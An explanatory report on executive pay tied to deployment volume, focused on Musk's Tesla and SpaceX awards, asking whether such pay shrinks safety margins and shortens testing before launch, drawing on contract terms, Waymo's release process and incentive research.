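# Executive pay tied to deployment volume and its effect on safety testing and launch delay

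## How executives are paid for growth, and what a safety margin is

Executive pay is the money and shares that a company gives its most senior managers. At large listed companies, most of it depends on results, usually profit or the share price. Some boards also pay for deployment volume, which is the number of vehicles, robots, subscriptions or users that the company has brought into service. Tesla's 2025 award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, combines such counts with targets for profit and market value, according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). Paying for volume raises a safety question because the executives who receive this pay often help decide when a product is ready, and more testing usually delays the launch.

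### The parts of a pay package

Salary is fixed and makes up a small part of a top executive's pay at a large company. The annual bonus is cash for meeting one year's goals. Most of the rest comes as shares or rights to shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at the price on the day the option is granted, so an option at $40 is worth $10 if the share reaches $50 and nothing if it falls to $38. Restricted shares pass to the executive after a waiting period if she still works for the company, and they keep some value even if the price drops. Performance shares also require the company to reach specified targets, most often over three years. An award "vests" when the executive's right to it becomes final. Large awards often come in parts called tranches, which the executive earns separately by meeting a target for each.

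Chen and Yu (2026) report in *CEO Pay Trends* that the median chief executive among the 500 largest US public companies by revenue received $16.9 million for 2025. *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, by Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues, breaks down chief executive pay using the 2025 filings of S&P 500 companies. The medians were $7.1 million in performance shares, $3.5 million in restricted shares and $2.5 million in cash from incentive plans. Hylas and Sine (2025) found in *Pulse on Pay* that 42% of S&P 500 companies used options, down from 68% in 2012, while 95% used performance shares. All the dollar figures for shares are estimates made on the day of the grant, and the executive may eventually collect far more, or nothing.

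The board of directors sets this pay, normally through a compensation committee of a few of its members. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, shareholders of US companies have also had a "say-on-pay" vote, which does not bind the board. Shareholders rarely vote against the pay. Tonello and colleagues count 31 defeats in 2025 across the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US companies. The US markets regulator, the SEC, requires companies to publish the pay of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executive officers. In 2026 it proposed to drop the compulsory vote for most public companies, though the law firm Morrison & Foerster notes that the present rules apply until the SEC adopts a final one. Disclosure at the largest companies would not change, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation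 Disclosure Changes* (2026). For anyone studying launches, the disclosure rule's narrow coverage matters more than its future, because the manager who runs a test programme will seldom be one of the five people it covers.

About 90% of companies use profit as a measure for the annual bonus. For long-term awards, the most common measure is total shareholder return, which is the rise in the share price plus dividends. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, found that S&P 500 companies that mix financial and non-financial goals in the annual bonus typically give the non-financial ones about 30% of the weight. That 30% covers safety, customers, staff and strategy. On a $2.5 million bonus, it is $750,000, roughly a tenth of the median grant of performance shares. Long-term awards depend almost entirely on financial measures, so it is unusual for one to be based on the number of robots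 or subscriptions.

### Units, market value and profit

A board that wants to reward growth can measure it by units or subscriptions sold, market capitalisation (the share price times the number of shares), or profit. An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A carmaker has 500 million shares at $40 each and is worth $20 billion. It plans to sell a driver-assistance feature by subscription at $20 a month and expects 25,000 new subscribers every month from launch. The rest of the business will earn $1.055 billion this year.

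If the feature launches in January, it brings in $36 million by December and costs $96 million in engineering, support and advertising. If the company waits until July, revenue falls to $9 million and spending to $60 million. Investors prefer the earlier launch, so the shares rise to $46 if the company launches in January and fall to $38 if it waits.

| What the board counts | Target for the year | Launch in January | Launch in July |
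|---|---|---|---|
| Active subscriptions | 250,000 | 300,000: met | 150,000: missed |
| Market capitalisation | $25 billion | $23 billion: missed | $19 billion: missed |
| Company profit | $1 billion | $995 million: missed | $1.004 billion: met |

A volume milestone is a pay condition met at a set number of units, subscriptions or users. An executive with this condition loses the whole milestone payment if the launch is delayed, while one with a profit target gains from the delay. A market-value milestone requires the company's market capitalisation to stay above a set level. It pays nothing this year whether the launch is in January or later, though a January launch brings the payment closer.

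The subscription target in the table also has a cliff. The board pays nothing at 249,999 subscriptions and pays in full at 250,000. Boards can make the jump smaller by using a sliding scale between a minimum and a maximum.

If a serious fault is discovered two years after the launch, repairs and lawsuits cut profit, and investors may sell their shares. The running total of vehicles delivered does not change. A count of active subscriptions falls only if customers cancel, so even two volume milestones can respond differently to the same fault.

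### Threshold, gate and margin

A safety margin is the gap between the evidence of safety a company has at launch and the least that would be acceptable. Suppose a driving feature changes lanes on motorways while the driver watches. Before launch, test drivers cover one million miles, and engineers count each time a driver had to take over to avoid a crash. The company has concluded that it could accept at most 20 such takeovers per million miles. Its testing threshold, the result the feature must achieve before release, is stricter and allows no more than 10. At the release gate, a named person or body reviews the result and can stop or delay the launch.

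The threshold is stricter than the limit because a test can understate the true rate by chance. Suppose the drivers record 8 takeovers in a million miles. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events, puts the true rate below about 14 per million miles with 95% confidence. The safety margin is the gap between 14 and the limit of 20.

The European Union has adopted the same idea for the most capable AI models. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice agree, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to release a model only if its risks are acceptable with a safety margin included. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, safeguards that users get around, and abilities that improve after the assessment. Developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but they must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre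 at Georgetown University, explains that this prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before deciding whether to deploy.

Real thresholds are less exact than 10 in a million. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists who test automated driving at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One described releases in stages, each with a mileage target. Another said it is hard to know how many road miles are enough. The interviewees combined mileage with scenario coverage, certification results and engineering judgment, and they had no common standard for "safe enough". When a threshold depends partly on judgment, a company can reduce its safety margin without breaking any written rule.

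*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, decides whether to release each new version. The company judges the version on twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, cybersecurity and obedience to traffic rules. A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts. It can approve a release with limits, by capping the fleet's mileage or spreading the release over time. In the past, a single event has blocked an entire deployment. All nine authors work for Waymo, and the paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how large the safety margin is.

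A margin can shrink in three ways, and the lane-changing feature can illustrate each.

The company loosens its test threshold, allowing 15 takeovers in the million test miles instead of 10. A feature that records 15 now passes, although its true rate could be as high as 23 per million, above the limit of 20.

If the company stops the test early, after 250,000 miles and 2 takeovers, the observed rate is still 8 per million miles, as in the full test, and a slide for the board would look the same. But a rate based on only two takeovers is less certain, and the true rate could now be as high as 25 per million.

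The test drivers notice that the feature does not recognise a fire engine parked across a lane at night. They drove few night miles, so this fault accounts for only one of the 8 takeovers. The feature passes, and the company releases it with a warning in the manual and a plan to fix the fault later. The overall score is unchanged, but it does not show the risk to people who drive at night. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems that act on a user's behalf, addresses this problem with "hard blocks", critical failures that stop a release however good the average is. At Waymo, by contrast, no criterion formally outranks the others, and the Safety Board weighs them together.

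Two of these are familiar to the testers whom Song and colleagues interviewed. Specialists at two companies said that limits on time, equipment and development schedules can restrict how much a team tests or force it to accept known limitations. Schedules put pressure on testing at companies of every kind, and the testers explained this pressure without being asked about executive pay, which the interview guide did not cover.

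### What a delay costs when nobody earns volume pay

The hypothetical carmaker made more profit by waiting only because some of its spending moved into the next year. Over a longer period, a delay usually costs money. The company keeps paying its development team, customers buy from a rival and stay with it, and a new drug's patent term keeps running before the drug goes on sale.

Investors react quickly to launch delays. Hendricks and Singhal, in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), studied 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised launch date. The announcement cut a company's market value by 5.25% on average, or $119 million in 1991 dollars. According to Dixon's report for Georgia Tech, a later study by the same researchers put the loss at about 12%, and they judged the reaction rational because delays also hurt profitability. Mitchell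 (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, also found losses among S&P 500 companies between 1999 and 2018. When Boeing postponed its 787 airliner, its suppliers' shares fell too, including those of suppliers not involved in the 787.

These averages probably overstate the cost of delaying a launch for safety. Companies also miss launch dates because of poor management or a shortage of resources, and part of the fall in their shares may be investors' reaction to those problems. Drug development offers a more direct measure. A day's delay costs about $500,000 in lost sales and $40,000 in trial expenses, according to Applied Clinical Trials. At that rate, six more months of testing would cost nearly $100 million. That is low by past standards. The research centre behind the estimate, Tufts CSDD (2025), lists a report whose title puts a day's value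 at 20% of its level in the era of blockbuster drugs.

All of this is commercial pressure, the cost of a delay to the company. Even a chief executive who earns only a salary feels it, because the board can dismiss her if the company falls behind. Pay pressure is the cost of the same delay to the executive. Owning shares links the two, since someone who holds $50 million of stock loses about $2.6 million when the price drops by 5.25%. With a volume milestone, the company can gain while the executive loses, as in the carmaker's case, where the July launch improved the year's profit but cost the executive her whole award.

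A rushed launch at a company with a volume award is by itself weak evidence that the award caused the rush, since the company might have rushed anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that face similar competition but pay their executives differently, or from following one company before and after it changed its pay plan.

### Four positions

Critics of volume pay argue that it reduces safety margins, because an executive who has not yet reached a milestone personally loses money with every extra month of testing. Others reply that long-dated equity already gives executives a reason to protect safety, since an executive who cannot sell her shares for years will still own them when a fault comes to light. A third group agrees that volume pay is dangerous but thinks safety conditions in the pay contract can correct the problem. A fourth group doubts that any contract can,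 and would give the launch decision to people who are not paid for launching.

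## What the largest current awards pay for

Elon Musk runs both Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and each has promised him shares that depend partly on how much it deploys. Tesla's award is easier to examine because the company published the whole contract in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which also records the November 2025 shareholder vote.

Musk can earn up to 423,743,904 shares, in 12 tranches of 35,311,992 each. Tesla preliminarily valued the award at $87.75 billion. He has ten years from 3 September 2025 to meet the conditions, and each tranche requires a market-value milestone and a number of operational milestones.

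For the first tranche, Tesla must reach a market value of $2.0 trillion. The milestone rises by $500 billion with each tranche to $6.5 trillion for the tenth, then to $7.5 trillion for the eleventh and $8.5 trillion for the twelfth. Tesla's average market value must reach the milestone over both the past six months and the past 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price isn't enough.

For the first tranche Musk needs any one of twelve operational milestones, for the second any two, and so on up to all twelve. Four of them are volume milestones:

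- 20 million vehicles delivered since Tesla's first
- 10 million active subscriptions to FSD ("Full Self-Driving"), its driving software
- 1 million robots delivered since the date of the award
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight goals are levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and a few other items. Tesla must earn $50 billion over four consecutive quarters, then $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion, and finally $400 billion in three separate years. To receive the last two tranches, Musk must also develop a succession plan that the directors approve.

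Musk can meet the milestones in any order, so the four volume milestones would be enough for the first four tranches if Tesla's market value reached $3.5 trillion, even if profit did not grow. He could also earn eight tranches on profit without Tesla delivering any robots. The early tranches are likely to depend on volume, though. The quarterly figures in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) add up to adjusted EBITDA of $15.3 billion for the year to June 2026, less than a third of the lowest profit target.

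### What counts towards a volume milestone

The agreement defines FSD as an advanced driving system "capable of performing transportation tasks that provide autonomous or similar functionality" in specified conditions. The definition sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. A robotaxi is defined as a vehicle that uses FSD to offer rides without a human driver on board, also with no safety standard. Vehicle safety law still applies to Tesla, and the company can set its own testing thresholds, but a version of FSD that barely passes counts as much toward the award as one with a wide safety margin.

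The subscription count includes customers who pay once for indefinite access as well as those who pay monthly. It excludes free trials, and a customer with two subscriptions counts twice. Tesla now uses this definition when it reports subscriptions to investors, and the figure includes the supervised version of FSD, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Musk could therefore meet this milestone without Tesla ever removing the driver. The robotaxi milestone, however, excludes cars with a safety driver in them. Of the four volume milestones, it most directly rewards an early decision that the software is ready to drive alone.

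"Bot" covers much more than Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. It includes any mobile product that uses artificial intelligence, except vehicles, so a million small, cheap machines would qualify under a literal reading. The board's disinterested directors administer the award and have the final say on how to count bots, but they must interpret the terms in line with the award's aims.

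A single car can also count towards three of the four milestones if Tesla delivers it, sells an FSD subscription for it and puts it into service as a robotaxi. A delay to the driving software can slow progress on all three, though the effect on the vehicle total would be small because a million robotaxis are only a twentieth of it.

Once Musk meets a milestone, it is "forever deemed achieved". If Tesla averaged 10 million subscriptions over the three months the agreement uses, then discovered a fault so serious that it switched FSD off and half the customers cancelled, the milestone would still stand. Until he meets the milestone, the count of active subscriptions gives him some reason to avoid faults that would drive customers away, but afterwards only the share price does.

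### How tight the deadlines are

FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, Su's (2026) Tencent article on Tesla's results. Tesla (2026) announced in October that it delivered 486,532 vehicles in the same quarter. The table compares these and other recent figures with those required by September 2035.

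| Milestone | Position in autumn 2026 | Needed by September 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | About 10.2 million, with 1.74 million in the past four quarters | 1.1 million a year |
| 10 million FSD subscriptions | 1.74 million, up 67% in a year | Growth of about 22% a year |
| 1 million robots | First production units built | Almost the whole million |
| 1 million robotaxis | Driverless service in six US metropolitan areas by July | About eight years of present Cybercab capacity |
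| $50 billion of adjusted EBITDA | $15.3 billion in the year to June | Growth of about 14% a year |

The subscription deadline leaves Tesla plenty of time. It needs growth of about 22% a year to get from 1.74 million subscriptions to 10 million in just under nine years. If growth continued at 67% a year, Tesla would get there in early 2030. That pace will be hard to keep up, since Su reports that more than 75% of new cars delivered in North America already come with a subscription. Even so, a six-month launch delay would be very unlikely to make Musk miss the milestone.

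Musk also has plenty of time to meet the vehicle target. At the pace of the past four quarters, Tesla would deliver its 20 millionth vehicle in the spring of 2032, and it would still meet the deadline even if its sales fell by a third.

The robot target is harder to judge. *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%* (Li, 2026) reports that the first production Optimus robots have come off the line in Fremont, California. *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (Guo, 2026) reports that on the October results call, Tesla forecast deliveries to outside customers in 2027 and output of 20,000 robots a week by the end of that year. At that rate, a million robots would take 50 weeks, but the product has almost no manufacturing history. A robot also normally counts toward the target only when control of it passes to a third party, and Tesla planned to use the first ones itself to collect training data.

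The robotaxi deadline could become tight. Tesla says it has the installed capacity to build just over 125,000 Cybercabs, the cars it designed for this service, each year. At full output, a million would take about eight years. Tesla can build more factories and add other models to the fleet, and customers' own cars may count if they carry passengers on the company's behalf. Still, its driverless cars had covered only about two million miles by the end of September. If Tesla spent two more years testing before it expanded the service, it would have to build up the fleet much faster afterward.

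On the October call, a Tesla executive said the last part of the driving problem is the hardest and that the aim is a fleet that drives millions of miles without hurting anyone. Guo reports that the company expects to give some customers an unsupervised version of FSD around the middle of 2027. Musk's award includes no equivalent safety standard, and he would earn nothing extra if Tesla met the executive's standard before the launch rather than after.

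### The price of one tranche

For most of the volume milestones, then, the ten-year deadline gives Musk little reason to hurry. Tesla's market value gives him more.

At $2.0 trillion the first tranche would be worth about $7 billion to him. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) gives 3,755,723,871 shares outstanding in April 2026, so each share would be worth $532.52. The award pays Musk only for growth since the day of the grant, when a share cost $334.09. He must pay that amount to Tesla for each share or give up shares of the same value:

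- $2,000 billion ÷ 3,755,723,871 shares = $532.52 a share
- $532.52 − $334.09 = $198.43 gained on each share
- $198.43 × 35,311,992 shares = about $7.0 billion

This result depends heavily on the share count. Tesla had 3,325,819,167 shares in October 2025, before the award took effect, according to its *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended September 30, 2025* (2025). The increase since then is almost exactly the size of the award, so the newer count very probably includes Musk's own unearned shares. Without them, the share price at a market value of $2.0 trillion would be $601 and the tranche would be worth $9.4 billion. Under the agreement, market value is the share price multiplied by all outstanding shares, so $7.0 billion is the better estimate. By that measure, issuing the award raised Tesla's market value by about 13% with no change in the share price.

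The shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, making the company worth about $1.45 trillion. They would have to rise 38% and stay at that level to meet the first market-value milestone.

The companies that Hendricks and Singhal studied lost 5.25% of their market value on average when they announced a launch delay. If Tesla's share price fell by 5.25% from $532.52, it would drop by $28, and Musk's gain on the tranche would shrink by about $1 billion, or 14%. His percentage loss would be larger than an ordinary shareholder's because the $334.09 he owes on each share stays the same, as it would with a stock option. If the fall came before he had earned the tranche, it could also pull the averages of Tesla's market value below $2.0 trillion, and he would not earn it until they recovered.

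Tesla's own shares might react more strongly or less. Investors value the company at more than 400 times its net profit over the past four quarters, which was about $3.2 billion. Today's car business can hardly account for that valuation, so a good part of it presumably reflects robotaxis and robots that Tesla has yet to sell in any number. News of a long delay to these products, whatever the reason, would threaten the market-value milestones long before it threatened any deadline in 2035. A fatal crash could also lower the share price, so the same milestones can discourage a premature launch. Which effect is stronger depends on how soon Musk expects a fault to become public.

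### When a regulator stops a product

The agreement makes an exception for a "Covered Event", which is something outside Tesla's control that substantially harms its ability to meet the subscription, robot or robotaxi milestone. Wars and natural disasters qualify, as do laws, regulations and other "governmental action or inaction" that restrict FSD, robots or robotaxis. A regulator could therefore trigger the clause by being slow to approve a product, as well as by banning it.

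From September 2028, three years after the grant, Musk can earn a tranche on market value alone if there has been a Covered Event. He does not need to meet the usual number of operational milestones, but Tesla's average market value must meet the target over 30 days, six months and a full year.

Suppose that in 2030 a US regulator suspends Tesla's driverless service. Tesla has met one operational milestone, and its market value has averaged $2.6 trillion over each of the three periods. Under the ordinary rule, Musk has earned the first tranche and must wait for a second operational milestone to earn the second. Under the exception, he can earn the second tranche without that milestone.

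This exception could make him more willing to accept a regulator's demand for further tests. Without it, a two-year suspension might make him miss a milestone and lose every tranche that depended on it. That would give him a strong personal reason to fight the regulator or to put as many cars as possible on the road before a restriction took effect. Su reports that in 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla 21 requests about how the Cybercab meets federal safety standards.

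But the exception may also protect him when Tesla causes the restriction, because the agreement does not exclude government action that follows from a defect in the company's own product. Tesla's directors might decide that such a ban was within the company's control and refuse to apply the clause, or decide that it was the regulator's choice and apply it. The wording supports either reading, and any decision they make in good faith is final.

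A delay that Tesla chooses gets no such protection. If the company's engineers ask for another year of testing and Musk agrees, the usual number of milestones still applies, because nothing outside Tesla's control caused the delay. He could then be better off under this award if Tesla launches and a regulator stops it than if Tesla waits. That is an odd feature in a contract for someone with so much influence over launches, though the advantage would last only while Tesla's market value held up, and a suspension after a serious accident would probably lower it.

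The exception is broader than it first appears. The agreement does not specify how many missing milestones one event can replace. Although the heading refers only to the new products, the wording covers operational milestones in general, including the profit targets. The shareholder summary describes a Covered Event that happens after the third anniversary, but the agreement requires only the market-value test to come after that date, so an event in 2026 could count. Under the summary's terms, the agreement governs where the two differ.

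### How long Musk has to wait

Musk cannot immediately sell the shares in a tranche he earns. A tranche earned by 3 September 2030 vests in March 2033, seven and a half years after the grant, and one earned later vests in September 2035. He must also hold the shares for at least five years after earning them, except any he needs to sell to pay tax.

| Musk earns a tranche in | It vests in | He can sell from |
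|---|---|---|
| September 2028 | March 2033 | September 2033 |
| August 2030 | March 2033 | August 2035 |
| October 2030 | September 2035 | October 2035 |
| September 2035 | September 2035 | September 2040 |

Tesla would need growth of nearly 60% a year to reach 10 million subscriptions by the 2030 cut-off, which leaves far less slack than the 2035 date. Missing the cut-off would mainly affect how long Musk must stay at Tesla before the shares are securely his, adding two and a half years. It would barely change when he could sell, because a tranche earned two months later becomes saleable two months later.

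The five-year wait exposes Musk to losses from faults that appear after a launch. If a defect is discovered two years after he earns a tranche and the share price falls, he still owns the shares, which are worth nothing to him below $334.09. Tesla's board presents the holding period as a way to align his interests with those of other shareholders.

However, Musk can vote the shares in a tranche as he likes as soon as he earns them. Until then, he must vote them in proportion to other shareholders' votes. Each tranche carries a little under 1% of Tesla's votes, so if he values control of the company, he has a reason to want to reach the milestones early, whatever the holding period.

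The contract also requires him to keep working for Tesla as chief executive or as the executive in charge of product development or operations, so the person who gains from deployment must also have authority over the products.

The award is subject to Tesla's clawback policy, which, according to the summary for shareholders, lets the company recover shares if it restates its accounts and the corrected figures show that a tranche should not have vested. A recall or a fatal crash alone would not meet that condition. The board could later adopt a wider policy with stricter terms that would also apply to this award. But the agreement bars any policy that discriminates against Musk unless the law requires it, so the board could not choose to write a safety clawback for him alone.

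Musk could also lose shares he has earned if Tesla dismisses him for cause, in which case he forfeits everything that has not yet vested. If it dismisses him without cause, the earned shares vest immediately. Cause includes wilful gross neglect or misconduct that materially harms the company, but not if Musk reasonably and sincerely believed he was acting in its best interests. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it hurts Tesla. An honest but reckless decision to launch early would be hard to fit into this definition.

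Under the agreement, cause for dismissal also includes a continuous and wilful failure to follow the board's reasonable directives. If the directors ordered a delay and Musk kept defying them, they could dismiss him and he would lose every unvested share, but they would first have to be willing to give that order.

### How Tesla's shareholders voted

Shareholders approved the award by 1,892 million votes to 565 million, which is 77% of the votes cast for or against. At the same meeting they rejected a proposal on sustainability metrics in executive pay, with 9% in favour.

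A large majority of shareholders accepted Musk's award without a safety condition, but neither vote offered them a version with one. The second vote was on a proposal that asked Tesla to adopt targets and to report on whether it was feasible to include sustainability measures in senior executives' pay. Sustainability usually means emissions and working conditions as much as product safety, and some shareholders may have disliked the extra reporting more than the idea, so the result doesn't show that they opposed paying for safety.

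### SpaceX and very distant targets

SpaceX's awards have a similar structure but much more remote goals. In January 2026 its board granted Musk a billion shares in 15 equal tranches, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). He collects all of them only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least one million people. Fortune (2026) calls the package the largest in corporate history.

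A separate award of about 302 million shares is closer to an ordinary volume milestone. It pays out if SpaceX's data centres in orbit deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year and the company's market value reaches about $6.6 trillion. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), an article on the company's prospectus, estimates that this award could be worth $154 billion and the Mars award $583 billion. A terawatt is a rate of energy use, so "a year" leaves it unclear whether SpaceX must have that much capacity running or add that much every year. Either target would far exceed the output of the world's power stations, which together produce between 3 and 4 terawatts on average.

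SpaceX was worth about $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading in June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Its market value would have to triple to meet one condition of Musk's data-centre award, and the award would still pay him nothing until the computing capacity existed.

SpaceX's 100-terawatt target is so distant that it puts little pressure on any one launch. Holding back a rocket for three months to investigate a fault would hardly change the chance of reaching it. Tesla's volume milestones are much closer, and the company can reach the ones for subscriptions and vehicles by selling more of what it already sells.

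Both SpaceX measures can fall when the product fails, as can Tesla's counts of active subscriptions and working robotaxis. A data centre that breaks down in orbit stops delivering computing, and a colony that people leave has fewer inhabitants, so Musk has a reason to keep the products working at least until he meets the targets.

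## The case that volume pay thins safety margins

Critics of volume pay don't have to assume that executives are reckless or that anyone breaks a rule. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Executives put more effort into whatever their pay depends on.
2. A board can count vehicles or subscriptions exactly, but it has no comparable measure of a safety margin.
3. A month of extra testing is a month in which the product is not on sale.
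4. When a product fails, the executive bears only a small part of the harm.

If all four hold, an executive with influence over launches will sometimes release a product that the public would want tested for longer.

### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

The best-known statement of the basic idea is management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr collected cases of organisations that want one kind of behaviour but reward another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. He thought one cause was a fondness for objective measures, since publications are easier to count than good teaching is to score.

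In Kerr's terms, a company that pays executives for subscriptions at launch rewards A (subscriptions) while hoping for B (a product that has had enough testing). But Kerr offered examples rather than a theory, and they don't explain why paying for subscriptions should reduce testing instead of just failing to encourage it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied the missing step with a model of someone who has several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Suppose an executive divides her effort between deployment, t₁, and testing, t₂. The effort costs her C(t₁, t₂) in time and strain, and it brings the company a benefit of B(t₁, t₂). The board sees only a count of units, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck with variance σ². It has no usable measure of testing, so it pays her

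w = αx + β

where β is her salary and α is the payment per unit. If r measures how much she dislikes risk, the contract is worth this much to her:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

An executive paid for deployment volume increases her deployment effort until the burden of another unit equals α, the extra pay it brings. Testing brings her no extra pay, so she increases her testing effort only until more would become a burden. She still does some testing in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay.

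Deployment and testing usually compete, because a long day spent on the rollout makes an hour of testing more of a burden. When they compete, C₁₂ is positive, meaning that more of one kind of effort makes each additional hour of the other harder. If the board then raises α, the executive does more deployment work and, without being told to, cuts testing by C₁₂/C₂₂ hours for each extra hour of deployment. If that ratio is one half, ten more hours on deployment mean five fewer on testing.

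A board that understood this would set the payment per unit at

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the company of one more hour of deployment work, and B₂ is the value of one more hour of testing. The first bracket is the value of an hour of deployment work minus the value of the testing it displaces. If an hour of deployment is worth $1,000, an hour of testing is worth $3,000 and the ratio is one half, the bracket is $1,000 − $1,500 = −$500, and the board should pay nothing for deployment. The second bracket lowers the payment further when the count depends heavily on luck or the executive dislikes risk.

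B includes only what the company gains or loses, so B₂ leaves out the injuries a failure would cause to people the company never compensates. A board could follow the formula and still pay more for volume than the public would want.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze a case that resembles a launch. Home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although late builders are a common nuisance. In their model, the builder divides a fixed amount of attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she can't. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all of that attention into speed and none into care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract is a flat fee. Commercial construction contracts often do include timing clauses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyer's ability to specify and check the quality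 of the work.

Care collapses completely in the model because the builder is assumed to find both kinds of work equally tiring. A real executive would cut testing by less than that. Pay for volume could even increase testing if thorough tests win faster approval from a regulator, because testing then makes deployment easier and C₁₂ turns negative. The model also assumes that every unit earns the same payment, and its authors think it suits pay over a month or a year better than longer periods. Musk's Tesla award, by contrast, runs for ten years and pays in large steps.

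### Goals and attention

An executive in this model knows what she is neglecting. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argue that a specific, difficult goal can also stop people from noticing what they neglect. In an experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph that had both grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students whose goal named only one.

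In another cited experiment, people were given goals for both quantity and quality in choosing stocks. When both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. A board that adds a safety score to balance a volume milestone could see the same result, since volume will usually be easier to measure and its target easier to reach. Other experiments found that people with challenging goals chose riskier gambles and were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had just fallen short.

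Psychologists dispute how far this goes. Hundreds of studies show that specific, challenging goals improve performance, and Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who did much of that research, criticised *Goals Gone Wild*. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) defended the paper, arguing that goals, like a strong medicine, can do both good and systematic harm. Students correcting a brochure also differ greatly from a chief executive who employs test engineers to notice what she misses. The experiments make it plausible that a volume goal narrows attention, but they can't show how much of that narrowing persists in a large company.

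### Cliffs, deadlines and options

Most volume awards have features that a simple payment per unit lacks, and each changes the cost of a delay in its own way.

A cliff bonus, which pays out only if a target is met, concentrates the cost of delay at one point. Suppose the hypothetical carmaker gains 25,000 subscriptions a month after launch, and its chief executive earns $10 million if it reaches 250,000 by the end of December. Launching at the start of January would bring 300,000, so she could wait until the start of March without losing any money. Waiting until the start of April would leave the company at 225,000 and cost her the whole $10 million. If the board paid her $40 per subscription instead, every month of delay would cost her $1 million.

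The pressure on an executive to launch depends on how close she is to a milestone that raises her pay. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that managers inflate results when a jump in their pay is within reach, while those who are sure to miss it push income into the following year, when it may help them earn a bonus. By the same logic, an executive with no hope of reaching this year's milestone might be content to postpone a launch.

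One of Jensen's cases resembles a premature launch. Managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time for their bonuses. They finished the assembly in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense. Jensen reports lower profit but no safety problem. He proposes making pay rise in a straight line, with no jumps. That would remove the sudden gain from reaching a bonus target, but not the incentive to favour measured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

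A launch delay costs an executive more when her award has a deadline. If the $10 million were due whenever the 250,000th subscription arrived, a three-month delay would cost her three months' interest. With a deadline, the delay also makes her more likely to miss the date and lose the award. If that risk rises by ten percentage points, it adds $1 million to her expected loss. When the date is many years off, as with Tesla's targets for vehicles and subscriptions, a short delay adds hardly any risk.

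Behaviour can change sharply as a deadline approaches. Jensen describes the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech software company, where managers could earn multimillion-dollar bonuses for meeting quarterly sales targets. In one quarter, 90% of the unit's revenue came from 30 deals signed in the last nine days, and the company later had to cancel 21 of them. Ordóñez and colleagues describe a case involving physical danger, the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970, and by their account managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. Ford's goal was a product specification rather than a pay condition, so the case supports the claim about deadlines more than the one about pay.

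Options add a different distortion, because the holder gains when the share price rises but can't lose more than the option is worth. Suppose the price is $40 and the executive holds options to buy at $40. An early launch has an even chance of taking the price to $60 or to $10, while waiting takes it to $42 for certain. The early launch gives shareholders an average price of $35, so they would rather wait. Each of the executive's options pays $20 if the early launch succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $10, compared with $2 if she waits, so she would rather launch early.

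There is good evidence that options encourage risk in general. *Swinging for the Fences* (2013) uses the fixed multi-year cycles on which many companies grant options, which change an executive's pay for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2% to 6%. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, a financial risk that has little to do with testing. An earlier paper of the same name, by Sanders and Hambrick (2007), found that chief executives with many options produced more big losses than big gains. Other researchers have linked option pay to product recalls, which are much more directly related to safety.

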